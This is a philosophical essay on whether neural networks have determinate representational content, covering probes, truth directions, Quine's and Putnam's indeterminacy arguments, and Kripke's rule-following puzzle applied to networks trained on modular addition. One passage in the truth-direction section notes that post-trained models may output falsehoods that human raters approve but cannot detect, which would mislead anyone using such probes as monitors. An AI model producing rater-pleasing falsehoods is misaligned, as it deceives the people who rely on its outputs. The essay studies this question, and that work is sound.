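# Is there a determinate fact about what a neural network represents?

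## What does it mean to say that a network represents something?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Researchers who study the inside of a network often report that some part of it *represents* something, such as the edge of an object, the position of the pieces on a board, or the truth of a sentence. In machine learning the word usually means any internal encoding that helps the network do its job, and Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept that use as sound engineering vocabulary. Philosophers use the word in a stronger sense, in which a representation is *about* something and can be wrong about it, as a map or a belief can. They have long disputed whether any fact settles what a given state is about, and they now ask the same question about networks.

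### Activations, layers and directions

A network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the layer below by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The output is the unit's activation. Training sets the weights. An algorithm measures how badly the network did on an example, adjusts the weights so that the network does slightly better, and repeats this over millions or billions of examples (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). After training, the weights stay the same, while the activations change with every input.

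The activations of one layer form a list of *d* numbers, which picks out a point in a space of *d* dimensions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) looks most closely at Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and a *d* of 4,096. A direction in this activation space is another list of *d* numbers, *w*. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a single number that measures how far the activation lies along *w*. A direction can therefore draw on thousands of units at once, even if no single unit looks informative.

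Current language models mostly use a design called the transformer. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, illustrate it with the phrase "Mike Trout plays for the". The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Each layer then revises every vector, using information from earlier tokens but never from later ones. From the final vector for "the", the model computes a probability for each possible next token, and "Angels", the name of Trout's baseball team, should get a high one. The vector for the first word of a sentence therefore cannot reflect how the sentence ends, so a researcher who wants to know how a model has processed a whole statement looks at the vectors at its end.

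Developers train these models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of words of text and code. The result, a base model, continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on sample conversations, and then on people's rankings of its answers, so that it favours responses people judge helpful, honest and harmless. The most advanced models also learn at this stage to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The same weights are therefore trained to meet more than one standard of success, since the text that comes next can differ from the answer a rater prefers.

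### Vehicle and content

The lines on a road map represent roads. Philosophers call the lines the *vehicle* and what they represent the *content*. In a network, the vehicle is something a researcher can measure, such as the activation of one unit, a direction in activation space, or a pattern of activity across a layer. The content determines when the vehicle is correct and when it is in error.

Interpretability researchers tend to use the word "feature" both for the part of a network that represents something (the vehicle) and for what it represents (the content). *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's essay for these researchers, collects examples from two influential papers that each switch between the two senses. In one sentence, weights connect features to each other, so features are parts of the network, while in another, features are things in the world, such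 as the heads of dogs. This does little harm in daily work, but it obscures the difference between finding a vehicle and finding its content. A researcher can locate a vehicle exactly, edit it, and predict what the edit will do, and still have several candidate contents for it.

Even the vehicle needs to be specified carefully. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that a transformer has several kinds of vehicle, including directions and the distances between activations, which its attention mechanism computes. Mallory also argues that what the weights store should be distinguished from what passing activations carry. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that a single activation vector carries no information on its own, because a message is informative only relative to some way of decoding it. She takes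 the vehicle to be the whole pattern of activations over a task's inputs.

### Information, use and the possibility of error

On most naturalistic theories, a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses that information. Harding takes these two conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science and adds a third, that the state must be able to misrepresent.

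Information here has a precise sense. Smoke carries information about fire because knowing whether there is smoke reduces uncertainty about whether there is fire. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses this example and the standard measure, mutual information:

$$I(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

*H*(*X*) is the entropy of *X*, the average surprise at learning its value, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the average surprise that remains for someone who already knows *Y*. The difference between them measures the information *Y* carries about *X*, and it is zero if *X* and *Y* are independent. This measure is symmetrical, so fire carries exactly as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire. Representation does not seem symmetrical in that way, since a fire alarm may represent fire but fire does not represent the alarm. One thing can also carry information about many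 others. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, note that such a cell carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, and a small element of a texture. If carrying information were enough for representation, the cell would represent all of them at once.

The use condition rules out some of these candidates. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink at the factory that printed it. A traveller uses the information about the streets to get around and does nothing that depends on the information about the ink, so the map represents the streets and not the ink. Mopping up milk with the map wouldn't meet the condition, because it doesn't use any information the map carries.

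Representations can also be wrong. In one of Harding's examples, a language model judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. Whether or not this is right, it makes sense only if some state of the model can have content that is false of the sentence. The information a state carries does not account for this kind of error. Baker and colleagues imagine a person wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image, who reaches left for an object on the right. That person's visual states depend on the scene as closely as anyone else's, so measuring information would not reveal the error.

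Not everyone lists error as a separate condition. Yetman's account omits it, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for the purpose of measuring beliefs. Harding offers her criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition. But error matters most to whether content is determinate, because two attributions of content differ in substance only if they imply different conditions under which the state would be wrong.

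### What probes and interventions can test

Researchers can test whether a network's activations carry a piece of information and whether the network uses it. Grammatical number is an example. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a language model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is" as the next word. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get this wrong, because "cabinet" is singular. Suppose a researcher suspects that the activations at some layer represent whether the subject is singular or plural.

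To test for information, the researcher runs many sentences through the model, labels each one singular or plural, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations alone. If the probe does well on sentences outside its training set, the activations carry information about number, but the model may not use it. A powerful probe may also learn to compute the answer instead of reading it from the activations. This is one reason many researchers stick to linear probes, which can do little more than measure the activations along particular directions.

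To test whether the network uses the information about number, the researcher edits the activations during a run to remove that information, keeps everything else the same, and looks at the verb the network produces. Harding gives exact conditions for removing the information and for keeping everything else the same. Let *g*(*h*) be the probabilities that a probe assigns to "singular" and "plural" given an activation *h*, and let *a*(*h*) be the activation after the edit. The entropy of *g*(*a*(*h*)) must be higher than that of *g*(*h*) for every accurate probe that is a plausible stand-in for the way later layers read the activation. Probes for all other properties must give nearly the same output as before. No experiment can check every probe and every property, so Harding treats this as an ideal that real experiments approach to varying degrees.

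The edit must also impair the behaviour that the information is thought to support. Suppose that after "the man with the children" a model puts 99% on "is" and 1% on "are". If the edit moves this to an even split, the model was relying on information about number. If the model instead puts 99% on "was" and 1% on "were", its prediction may be worse, but the verb still agrees with "man", so the edit gives no evidence about whether the model uses information about number. Millière and Buckner report that erasing number information does impair agreement in language models, so there is good evidence that these models both carry that information and use it.

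The same tools might also be used to test for error. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are", and a probe reads its activation as plural. When a researcher pushes the activation toward singular, the model outputs "is" instead. Harding counts this sort of improvement as a sign of misrepresentation. But the original state counts as wrong only relative to a label that the researcher supplied, the number of the subject. A colleague might hold that the state represents the number of the *nearest noun*, "cabinets". In that case "plural" was correct, the error came from using that state to set the verb, and the intervention fixed the output by making the state false. The probe's reading and the effect of the intervention are the same on both accounts.

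Testing more sentences would help, up to a point. If the state follows the subject in nearly every sentence of this kind, the nearest-noun reading starts to look implausible. But even a near-perfect correlation does not show that the exceptions are mistakes. As Millière and Buckner argue, that requires a theory of what the state is *supposed* to stand for, and the repair experiment becomes evidence of misrepresentation only once such a theory has supplied a standard of correctness. Harding acknowledges that her criteria offer little guidance on how to fix determinate content. She also allows that if two properties go together so closely in the training data that no edit can change the information about one without changing the information about the other, it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which of them the activations represent.

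### Four ways of not being settled

What a network represents is *indeterminate* if no fact makes one attribution of content right and its rivals wrong. The stories about Sherlock Holmes, for example, give him no blood type. If a scholar argues that Holmes was type O, more evidence wouldn't settle the question, because there is no fact for it to reveal.

*Underdetermination* means that the evidence in hand does not decide between rival hypotheses, whether or not there is a fact that does. For example, a detective's clues so far may all fit two suspects, though one of them did it. *Ignorance* need not involve rival hypotheses or any evidence. Nobody knows how many coins Julius Caesar was carrying when he died, but there was a number. *Vagueness* occurs when a word has borderline cases. A man with a few hundred hairs may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, but nobody suspects that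 "bald" might mean "tall". The dispute about networks, by contrast, is over which property a state represents in the first place.

Indeterminacy implies underdetermination, because if no fact settles what a network represents, no evidence can settle it either. Underdetermination does not imply indeterminacy, though arguments about networks can easily assume that it does. An experiment that fails to separate two contents shows only that the evidence from that experiment leaves the matter open. To establish indeterminacy, one has to argue that all the facts would leave it open, including those nobody has collected. Indeterminacy can also be partial. The facts might rule out nearly every content that anyone could propose and still leave three or four.

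### The truth direction

A much-studied vehicle in language models gives this question a concrete form. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, fed models simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and recorded the activations at the punctuation mark that ends each statement. They then took the average activation for the true statements and subtracted the average for the false ones:

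$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

The vector θ is a *truth direction*, meaning that how far an activation lies along it helps to predict whether the statement is true. Marks and Tegmark also gave the model a few statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new false one, and added θ to the model's activations. This pushed the model toward labelling the new statement TRUE. So the direction plausibly meets both the information condition and the use condition, at least for statements like these.

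"The truth direction" is shorthand for several directions. Poulis and colleagues train a separate linear probe at each layer and call its weight vector that layer's truth direction. They find that the direction changes with the layer, the kind of task and the instructions in the prompt. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) finds that wording alone predicts truth little better than chance on most of the standard datasets, so the truth direction does not just reflect phrasing.

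*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) uses a one-layer toy model to suggest how a network that learns to predict text could develop such a direction. Each training text contains two claims, which are either both accurate or both random. A network that tracks whether the first claim is accurate can predict the second better by adjusting its confidence accordingly.

The obvious candidate for what the direction represents is that the statement is *true*. Another is that the statement is *widely believed*, since Marks and Tegmark concede that they cannot use their simple, uncontroversial statements to distinguish truth from close relatives such as "commonly believed". A third is that the statement *would appear in a reference work*. Millière and Buckner suggest that some probes that seemed to find truth had really picked up something like "is a simple, positive sentence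 found on Wikipedia". If the model has been post-trained, a fourth candidate is that a human rater *would approve* the statement. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) warned that models trained to produce text that people rate highly may output errors that the raters cannot detect.

Burns and colleagues hoped to find truth by looking for a direction along which a statement and its negation take opposite values. But being widely believed and being in the encyclopedia roughly fit this pattern too, since a statement and its negation are seldom both widely believed or both in the encyclopedia. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved the much more general result that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency structure on which the method relies.

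The rival contents do differ on other statements. Many people believe that goldfish forget everything within seconds, which is false and which a good reference work would not assert. Every rater may miss a flaw in a long piece of software, and so approve the false statement "this code is safe". The choice of content matters in practice here. A high reading on that statement is an error by the model if the direction represents truth, but it is accurate if the direction represents approval. In the second case, anyone who relies on the reading to catch what the raters missed has misunderstood what it measures.

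More data may not settle what the direction represents. Suppose someone tests the model on the goldfish claim and the activation lies far along the direction. One researcher says that the direction represents common belief and that the model has this case right. Another says that it represents truth and that the model, like many people, is wrong about goldfish. The second reply is legitimate, because people who believe the myth do not mean "widely believed" by "true". The new data point therefore fits both accounts, and choosing between them requires a theory of what gives a state its content. Each theory below has to imply that the direction has one of the four contents, that it has some other content, or that there is no fact of the matter.

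## Why did Quine and Putnam think that reference is not settled?

The best-known arguments that nothing fixes content are about words, not networks. In 1960 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine concluded that nothing makes a speaker's word refer to (stand for) one kind of thing rather than another. Hilary Putnam later derived a similar result with a few lines of elementary mathematics, but he did not accept it and used it to argue against a rival philosophy. Quine argued that words could refer to different things without changing which sentences speakers accept, and Putnam argued that they could do so without changing which sentences are true.

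### A rabbit runs past

Quine imagined a linguist translating a language unrelated to any she knows, without an interpreter or dictionary. He called this *radical translation*. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". She writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a guess, then tests it by asking "Gavagai?" when another rabbit or an owl appears and noting whether the speaker agrees. Suppose speakers accept and reject "Gavagai" in the same situations in which she would accept and reject "Lo, a rabbit". The two sentences then have the same *stimulus meaning*, Quine's term for the sensory stimulations that prompt a speaker to accept or reject a sentence.

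This is good evidence about how to translate the sentence, but it doesn't settle what the word "gavagai" refers to. Anyone who sees a rabbit also sees an undetached part of a rabbit, such as an ear, and a rabbit stage, which is a brief slice of the animal's life. A linguist who had written "Lo, an undetached rabbit part" would have got the same answers in every test. Pointing doesn't help either, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of one.

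The linguist could try to settle the matter by asking. She points to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and says "Is this gavagai the same as that one?" If the speaker says yes, "gavagai" seems to mean the whole animal, because the ear and the foot are different parts. But she also had to guess which local phrase means "is the same as". If that phrase means "is part of the same rabbit as", the speaker should still say yes, and "gavagai" can still refer to rabbit parts. A translator can keep an odd translation of one word by adjusting the translations of others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a long dispute over how far such adjustments can go. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor developed stronger versions of the objection that the linguist can just ask, while Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard replied that a translator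 can always find another set of adjustments, however unnatural.

### Proxy functions and the argument from below

The rabbit case depends on the fact that parts always accompany wholes. Quine later found a method that works without this assumption. A *proxy function* gives every object a partner that no other object shares. We then reinterpret each name to refer to the partner of its original referent, and each predicate to apply to the partners of the things it originally applied to. *Ontological relativity II* (2019), a set of lecture notes, applies this to "Harry is tall", using a function that pairs each thing with the rest of the universe. "Harry" now refers to everything except Harry, and "is tall" applies to whatever remains when a tall thing is removed from the universe, so the sentence has the same truth value as before.

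Philosophers call this the argument from below, because it works on the parts of sentences, and they call its conclusion the *inscrutability of reference*. It needs the behaviourist premise that nothing bears on what a word refers to except speakers' dispositions to accept or reject whole sentences, given what they sense and what else they accept. If the connection between a particular word and a particular object also counted, two schemes could agree about every sentence and one of them could still be wrong. Quine accepted the premise because people learn a language from what others observably do, so he thought meaning could not contain anything that behaviour does not reveal.

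Even if the premise is granted, the argument may fail. Reynolds (1994), in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, considers a function that sends London to Mount Everest, Everest to the Moon and the Moon to London. "London is foggy" becomes, in effect, "Everest is the partner of a foggy place". The two sentences have the same truth value, but someone who came to believe that Everest had never existed would still accept the original and would reject the substitute. The substitute also implies that Everest exists, which the original does not. By Quine's own test, then, it is the worse translation. This is a fair objection to Quine, who held that all evidence about reference is evidence about how to translate sentences. But it does not rule out the reassignment itself, and Reynolds grants that such mismatches between sentences do not show that the new referents are wrong.

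### Rival manuals and the argument from above

Quine preferred a different argument, which starts from whole theories. Suppose the linguist wants to translate a foreign scientist's physics. She can match the sentences about observable events by the method she used for "Gavagai", but much of the theory concerns things nobody observes directly. Quine held that two different physical theories, A and B, can agree about everything observable. The linguist believes A. Under one translation manual, the scientist also believes A, and under a rival manual, the scientist believes B. Both manuals fit everything the scientist says or would say in any circumstances, but they attribute different beliefs, and a sentence that is true under one may be false under the other. This conclusion, the indeterminacy of translation, goes further than the inscrutability of reference, which doesn't affect any sentence's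 truth value.

Noam Chomsky objected that Quine had found only ordinary underdetermination. Evidence also leaves physical theories open, and nobody infers from this that there is no fact about electrons. Quine replied that translation stays open even after the physics is settled. Even if physical theory A is true and we fix every fact about nature that it implies, the linguist can still attribute either A or its rival B to the foreigner, and no further fact makes one attribution correct.

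That reply works only if the physical facts relevant to meaning are all facts about dispositions to speak. "Every fact about nature" includes the facts about the foreigner's neurons, and Quine needed a reason to think that those don't settle the choice either. He deliberately set the nervous system aside because he was interested in the usage that a community teaches and corrects, which people do without examining anyone's nerves. He accepted that a bilingual might have one particular translation scheme built into the brain, but said that another bilingual could have an incompatible scheme built in and speak each language in just the same way. This shows that speech doesn't settle which scheme a person has, but facts about the brain still might.

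Robert Kirk raised a related difficulty, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises as a dilemma. If there are no facts about translation beyond how the observation sentences match up, indeterminacy follows at once and the argument doesn't need the rival physical theories. If there are further facts, the rival theories establish only the underdetermination that Chomsky had already conceded.

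### Putnam's permutation argument

Putnam argued against metaphysical realism without relying on a premise about behaviour. Metaphysical realism holds that the world consists of objects independent of human minds, that a theory is true if its words correspond to those objects in the right way, and that even an ideal theory might be false. In *Realism and Reason*, Putnam (1977) imagines a theory that is consistent, elegant and right about every observation. If the world contains enough things, some way of pairing the theory's terms with those things will make the theory true. The realist can answer that this is not the intended pairing, but must then explain what makes any pairing the intended one. In *The Limits of Realism*, Button (2013) stresses that Putnam did not conclude that words lack determinate reference. Putnam thought that conclusion incoherent and took this as a reason to reject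 the realism that led to it.

The permutation argument, which Putnam published in 1981, raises the same question with less machinery. Take a language with names and predicates, and a domain of objects for it to describe. An interpretation *I* assigns to each name *n* an object *I*(*n*), and to each predicate *P* the set *I*(*P*) of objects it is true of. The sentence "*n* is *P*" is true if *I*(*n*) belongs to *I*(*P*). Now let π be a permutation of the domain, a reshuffle that sends every object to exactly one object and leaves none without a sender. Define a new interpretation *J*:

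$$J(n) = \pi(I(n)), \qquad J(P) = \{\pi(x) : x \in I(P)\}$$

Because π never sends two objects to the same place, π(*I*(*n*)) belongs to *J*(*P*) exactly when *I*(*n*) belongs to *I*(*P*). Every simple sentence therefore keeps its truth value. Relations work the same way, with each pair (*x*, *y*) becoming (π(*x*), π(*y*)). Sentences built with "not" and "and" keep their truth values because these depend only on the truth values of their parts. "Something is *P*" keeps its truth value because *J*(*P*) is empty exactly when *I*(*P*) is, and "everything is *P*" does because π covers the whole domain. So the two interpretations agree on every sentence of the language.

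Button illustrates this with a language that has three names and the predicate "is a cat". Suppose the objects *a* and *b* are cats and *c* is a cherry, and add a relation, "chases". Let π send *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*.

| Expression | Original interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Ajax" | *a* | *b* |
| "Betty" | *b* | *c* |
| "Chad" | *c* | *a* |
| "is a cat" | {*a*, *b*} | {*b*, *c*} |
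| "chases" | {(*a*, *b*)} | {(*b*, *c*)} |

"Betty is a cat" was true because *b* belongs to {*a*, *b*}. It is still true because "Betty" now refers to *c*, a cherry, and *c* belongs to {*b*, *c*}, the new set for "cat". "Chad is a cat" stays false, although "Chad" now refers to a real cat. "Ajax chases Betty" stays true because the permutation also moves the pair that "chases" applies to, and "there are exactly two cats" stays true because both sets have two members. Three objects have six permutations, and each of the five that move any object gives a different scheme of reference under which every sentence in the language keeps its original truth value.

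Putnam's argument is hard to fault on its mathematics. As Button points out in *The Metamathematics of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments*, the proof needs only a very weak set theory, which anyone who does much mathematics already accepts. A better objection is that a scheme of reference must preserve a sentence's truth *condition* as well as its truth value: "Ajax is a cat" would be false if Ajax were a dog. Putnam answered by permuting the objects in each possible situation separately. Vann McGee replied that a name should refer to the same object in every situation in which that object exists, and arbitrary permutations for different situations violate this. McGee's requirement rules out many of the permuted schemes, but one can still ask what imposes it, as with every such requirement.

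### Causes, and "just more theory"

Most people's first reply to the permutation argument is that cats cause people to say "cat" and cherries don't. On this view, an interpretation counts as intended only if it respects the causal connections between words and things, and the permuted one does not. But defenders of this reply must say which of a word's many causes are the appropriate ones. The reply also doesn't settle reference to objects that cause nothing. Numbers are usually thought to be such objects, so one could permute them among themselves without breaking any causal rule.

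Putnam thought the reply fails for a more basic reason. He says that how "causes" can refer to one particular relation is as much of a puzzle as how "cat" can refer to cats. Suppose the realist adds the sentence "Cats cause people to say 'cat'" to the theory. The permutation moves every pair that "causes" applies to, just as it did for "chases". The new sentence is then true even though "cat" still applies to the cherry. This rejoinder is known by the phrase "just more theory", because it treats the causal account of reference as another set of sentences that a permuted interpretation can make true.

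Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, answers that this misunderstands what a constraint is. The constraint requires that "cat" refer to things that really are causally connected to its use, whatever "causes" might refer to on some other scheme. An interpretation does not meet it merely by making the sentences of the causal theory true. A sceptic can always ask what fixes the reference of the words in which the realist states the constraint, so the realist can never win the argument, but Lewis holds that this does not make the realist wrong.

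Lewis seems to be right about the logic, but his view requires that something fix reference without anyone having chosen it. If speakers made a theory of reference true by agreeing to it, their agreement would consist of more words and thoughts in need of interpretation, and Putnam's rejoinder would succeed. Lewis is sure that some constraint exists because he finds the alternative incredible, but neither this reason nor the distinction between conforming to a constraint and describing it identifies the constraint. Khlentzos (2025), in *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, says that the realist must still explain what makes an interpretation intended, beyond its fit with every observation and every theoretical requirement.

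### Natural properties

Lewis's own candidate is that some classes of things are more *eligible* than others for words to refer to. The members of some classes, such as the class of silver things, resemble one another regardless of how people classify them. Most classes are miscellaneous. The class of *grue* things falls in between, where "grue" applies to green things up to some date and to blue things afterwards. Lewis proposes that the more natural a class is in this sense, the more eligible it is. On his view, the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between choosing eligible referents and making what people say come out true. In the example above, the permuted "is a cat" applies to a cat and a cherry. It does no better than the original at making sentences true and is far less natural, so Lewis's proposal favors the original.

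Lewis's proposal requires an objective ranking of properties by naturalness. Button says that this idea sounds like an article of faith, and that nothing guarantees the ranking will pick out a single best interpretation. Lewis also counts the properties of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, as the most natural, but few ordinary words refer to those, so he needs a trade-off between naturalness and truth. He admits that the terms of this trade-off are vague and accepts that some indeterminacy will remain.

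Naturalness also does less to settle what names refer to. Suppose π had merely swapped the two cats, in a language whose only predicate is "is a cat". That predicate would still apply to exactly *a* and *b*, so it would be just as natural, but "Ajax" and "Betty" would have exchanged referents. The swap could make the interpretation less natural only if the language had other predicates that distinguish the two cats.

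Lewis's appeal to naturalness works well against Putnam's drastic reassignments of reference but poorly against Quine's milder ones. Lewis concedes in a footnote that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts seem only a little less eligible as referents than rabbits, if they are less eligible at all, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his view as favouring rabbits over undetached rabbit parts.

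### What changes when the speaker is a network

Quine's linguist could not look inside her informant's head. A researcher can read every activation in a network and edit any of them, so it would be odd to rule in advance that only the outputs count. Imagine two networks that watch video and report rabbits, with identical outputs for every possible film. One keeps an internal record that follows each animal from frame to frame, and the other starts afresh with every frame. Quine's method would treat them alike. A researcher who had looked inside would have some reason to say that only the first represents a lasting animal. (A determined defender of rabbit stages could redescribe the record as one that links stages of the same animal, so inspection narrows the choice here without closing it.)

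This weakens the argument from above most, because that argument relied on counting only behaviour. Its conclusion might still be true of networks, but establishing it requires showing that the internal facts also leave the choice between translations open, which Quine never did.

The permutation argument still applies when we can inspect a network's internal workings. Suppose a researcher lists what each of a network's states represents in the world, and a critic applies a permutation to the contents on the list. This changes no weight, activation, output or effect of an intervention, because none of these depended on the list, so a complete recording of the network's internal workings fits both lists equally well. For example, a unit that becomes active whenever an image contains a cat may represent cherries on the critic's list.

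A natural and good objection is that the unit responds to cats and not to cherries. But this is a relation between the network and its surroundings, which we couldn't discover by examining the network alone. The objection also works only if a state represents something by responding to it, perhaps in some special way. Excluding the permuted list therefore requires a theory of content. If Lewis is right, such a theory can be true even if no sceptic ever accepts the terms used to state it.

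For a language model trained only on text, the training data cannot rule out the permuted list either. Reinterpreting the words in a corpus does not change the text, so the same training would produce the same weights whether "Denver" referred to Denver or to a cherry. If a state of the model is connected to the city, the connection must come through the people who wrote the text or through some other contact with the world.

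Lewis's argument against the sceptic is also weaker for networks than for people. He was convinced that human words such as "cat" refer, so he inferred that some constraint must settle what they refer to. Nobody has a comparable conviction about directions in a network's activation space, and it would not be very surprising if some of them had no determinate content.

If the truth direction separates true statements from false ones, it would still do so if we permuted the things the statements are about, because each statement would keep its truth value. A critic could instead permute the statements themselves, so that a high reading represents being paired with a true statement, but Lewis's ranking easily rules out that content. The ranking is much less help with the serious alternatives to truth, which are being widely believed and being likely to win a rater's approval. These are not miscellaneous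 properties, and choosing between them and truth is more like choosing between rabbits and rabbit parts. The rival readings of the goldfish case can also fit the same answers, as Quine's translations do, because they differ over whether the model has made a mistake. Unlike Quine's linguist, a researcher can examine how the model computes its answers. Evidence that the model computes its position along the direction from a record of how often people assert a claim would favour common belief in a way that no list of its answers could, but only if how a network computes a state bears on what the state represents.

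## Is there a fact about which rule a network has learned?

Quine deliberately ignored what goes on inside a speaker's head. In 1982 the American philosopher Saul Kripke published an argument, based on a reading of Wittgenstein, that reaches a similar conclusion without this restriction. Kripke's imaginary sceptic lets us consult every fact about a person's past behaviour and state of mind, and claims that none of them makes "plus" mean addition. Because the example is arithmetic, we can easily ask the same question about networks trained to add.

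### Plus and quus

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57 and you answer 125. The sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, *quus*:

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If that is what you meant by "plus", you should have answered 5. Kripke agrees that the suggestion is wild, but every sum you have done fits it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) stresses that the sceptic grants you perfect recall and asks which of the facts you recall made it true that you meant plus. If you still can't find one, she concludes that there isn't one. The argument also applies to what you mean today, because she can ask the same question about it tomorrow.

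If you reply that you learned a general method (make a heap of marbles for each number, push the heaps together and count), the sceptic can ask what you meant by "count", because you have only ever counted finitely many heaps.

Kripke's example resembles an older one by Nelson Goodman. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. If that date is still in the future, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits both the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and the hypothesis that all are grue, which predicts that emeralds first examined after the date will be blue. Goodman asked why the evidence supports only the first hypothesis, and answered that "green" has a better record of use in past predictions. Examining new emeralds after the date would show which hypothesis is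 true. But if you answer "125" tomorrow, that won't show whether you meant plus or quus, because you could have meant quus and made a mistake. Kripke goes beyond Goodman's question about what evidence supports and asks whether there is any fact about which one you meant.

### Are dispositions enough?

An obvious reply is that you were disposed to say 125 before anyone asked. Kripke objects that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers.

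Simon Blackburn answered that ordinary dispositions also cover cases that could never arise. A glass is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, though it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass could be the same glass there, whereas a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add the longest numbers. We can learn little about a person from what they would do with such a brain, since they would also be able to beat Magnus Carlsen at chess. Boghossian seems to be right.

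People are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. We want to say that she means plus and gets it wrong, but if her dispositions determine what she means, she means a function on which 28 is the right answer. Jared Warren proposed in 2020 that we count only the answers people give when they are clear-headed, and require that the proportion of answers other than the sum shrink towards zero as they do more sums. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone who meant a quus-like function might meet this condition while making mistakes all the time. This objection seems too quick, because on Warren's theory such a person means plus. The person who always forgets to carry is a harder case, since she may forget even when she is clear-headed.

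Kripke also objected that dispositions concern what you *will* say, while meaning concerns what you *ought* to say. Philosophers disagree about whether meaning involves an "ought" in any demanding sense, but the problems of finitude and error arise either way.

### Other replies, and Kripke's own

Lewis thought that to add big numbers is to go on in the same way as before, and that quadding is a less eligible meaning because its definition switches between cases. Boghossian sees no notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) uses symmetry to characterise what it is to extend a pattern consistently from short lists to longer ones, which might supply a notion of naturalness for one class of functions. Lewis would still need to explain why the symmetrical extension is the one a speaker means.

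Non-reductionists hold that the fact that someone means plus can't be explained in terms of anything more basic. Kripke called this desperate. Colin McGinn answered that the sceptic had assumed without argument that facts about meaning must reduce to other facts. Hannah Ginsborg defends a position in between. On her view, you mean plus if you are disposed to give certain answers and also take those answers to be appropriate, in a sense that doesn't depend on already having a rule.

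Kripke's "sceptical solution" accepts that no fact about Jones makes it true that she means addition, and describes when people may say that she does. They may say it if her answers agree with theirs often enough and her wrong answers are not bizarre. This practice is useful in everyday dealings such as buying five apples. But the sentence "Jones means addition" needs conditions for its correct use, and the sceptic can ask what fact makes those the conditions rather than some quus-like variant. Kripke can appeal to the community's agreement, but the community has also used the sentence only finitely many times.

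None of these replies has won general acceptance. Lawson (2025), in *Kripkenstein's Monster*, traces the deadlock to two demands. My grasp of a rule seems, from the inside, to guide my answers, but it also seems obvious from the outside that people can misapply the rules they follow. A theory that meets one demand tends to look inadequate by the other. If Lawson is right, the question should be somewhat easier for networks, because we don't have to suppose that a network consults its grasp of a rule. We need only ask what determines the correct outputs and which of the actual outputs are mistakes.

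### A network that adds

Addition modulo 59 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 59, just as 10 o'clock plus three hours is 1 o'clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks on this task. Each input is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 58, so there are 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, and anyone who has the weights can run them all and record the outputs. The weights and the computer's rounding rules determine every output, so there is a fact about which function the network computes on the inputs it accepts.

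Kripke was right that past use does not determine this function, and training gives an example. In what researchers call *grokking*, a network first gets every training example right while failing on nearly everything else, then much later suddenly starts to generalise. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Grokking Can Be Steered* using addition modulo 31, with 60% of the 961 possible pairs as training examples. A copy of such a network, saved after it has learned the training examples but before it generalises, is very close to a real quadder, because it agrees with addition on every example it was trained on and departs from it elsewhere. The finished network gives the same answers on those examples, but it has different weights and so computes a different function.

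However, nothing in the table of outputs marks any of them as an error. When Sager and colleagues changed the learning rule so that every neuron in one layer received a learning signal of the same size, average accuracy on the remaining pairs was 97.6%, or about nine wrong answers out of 384. One can describe such a network as adding with nine mistakes, or as flawlessly computing a function that differs from addition in nine places. Kripke made a similar point about machines, arguing that a slipping gear counts as a malfunction only relative to what the designer intended. Nobody designed these weights, but somebody chose the training target, and theories that base content on training history try to derive a standard of correctness from such facts.

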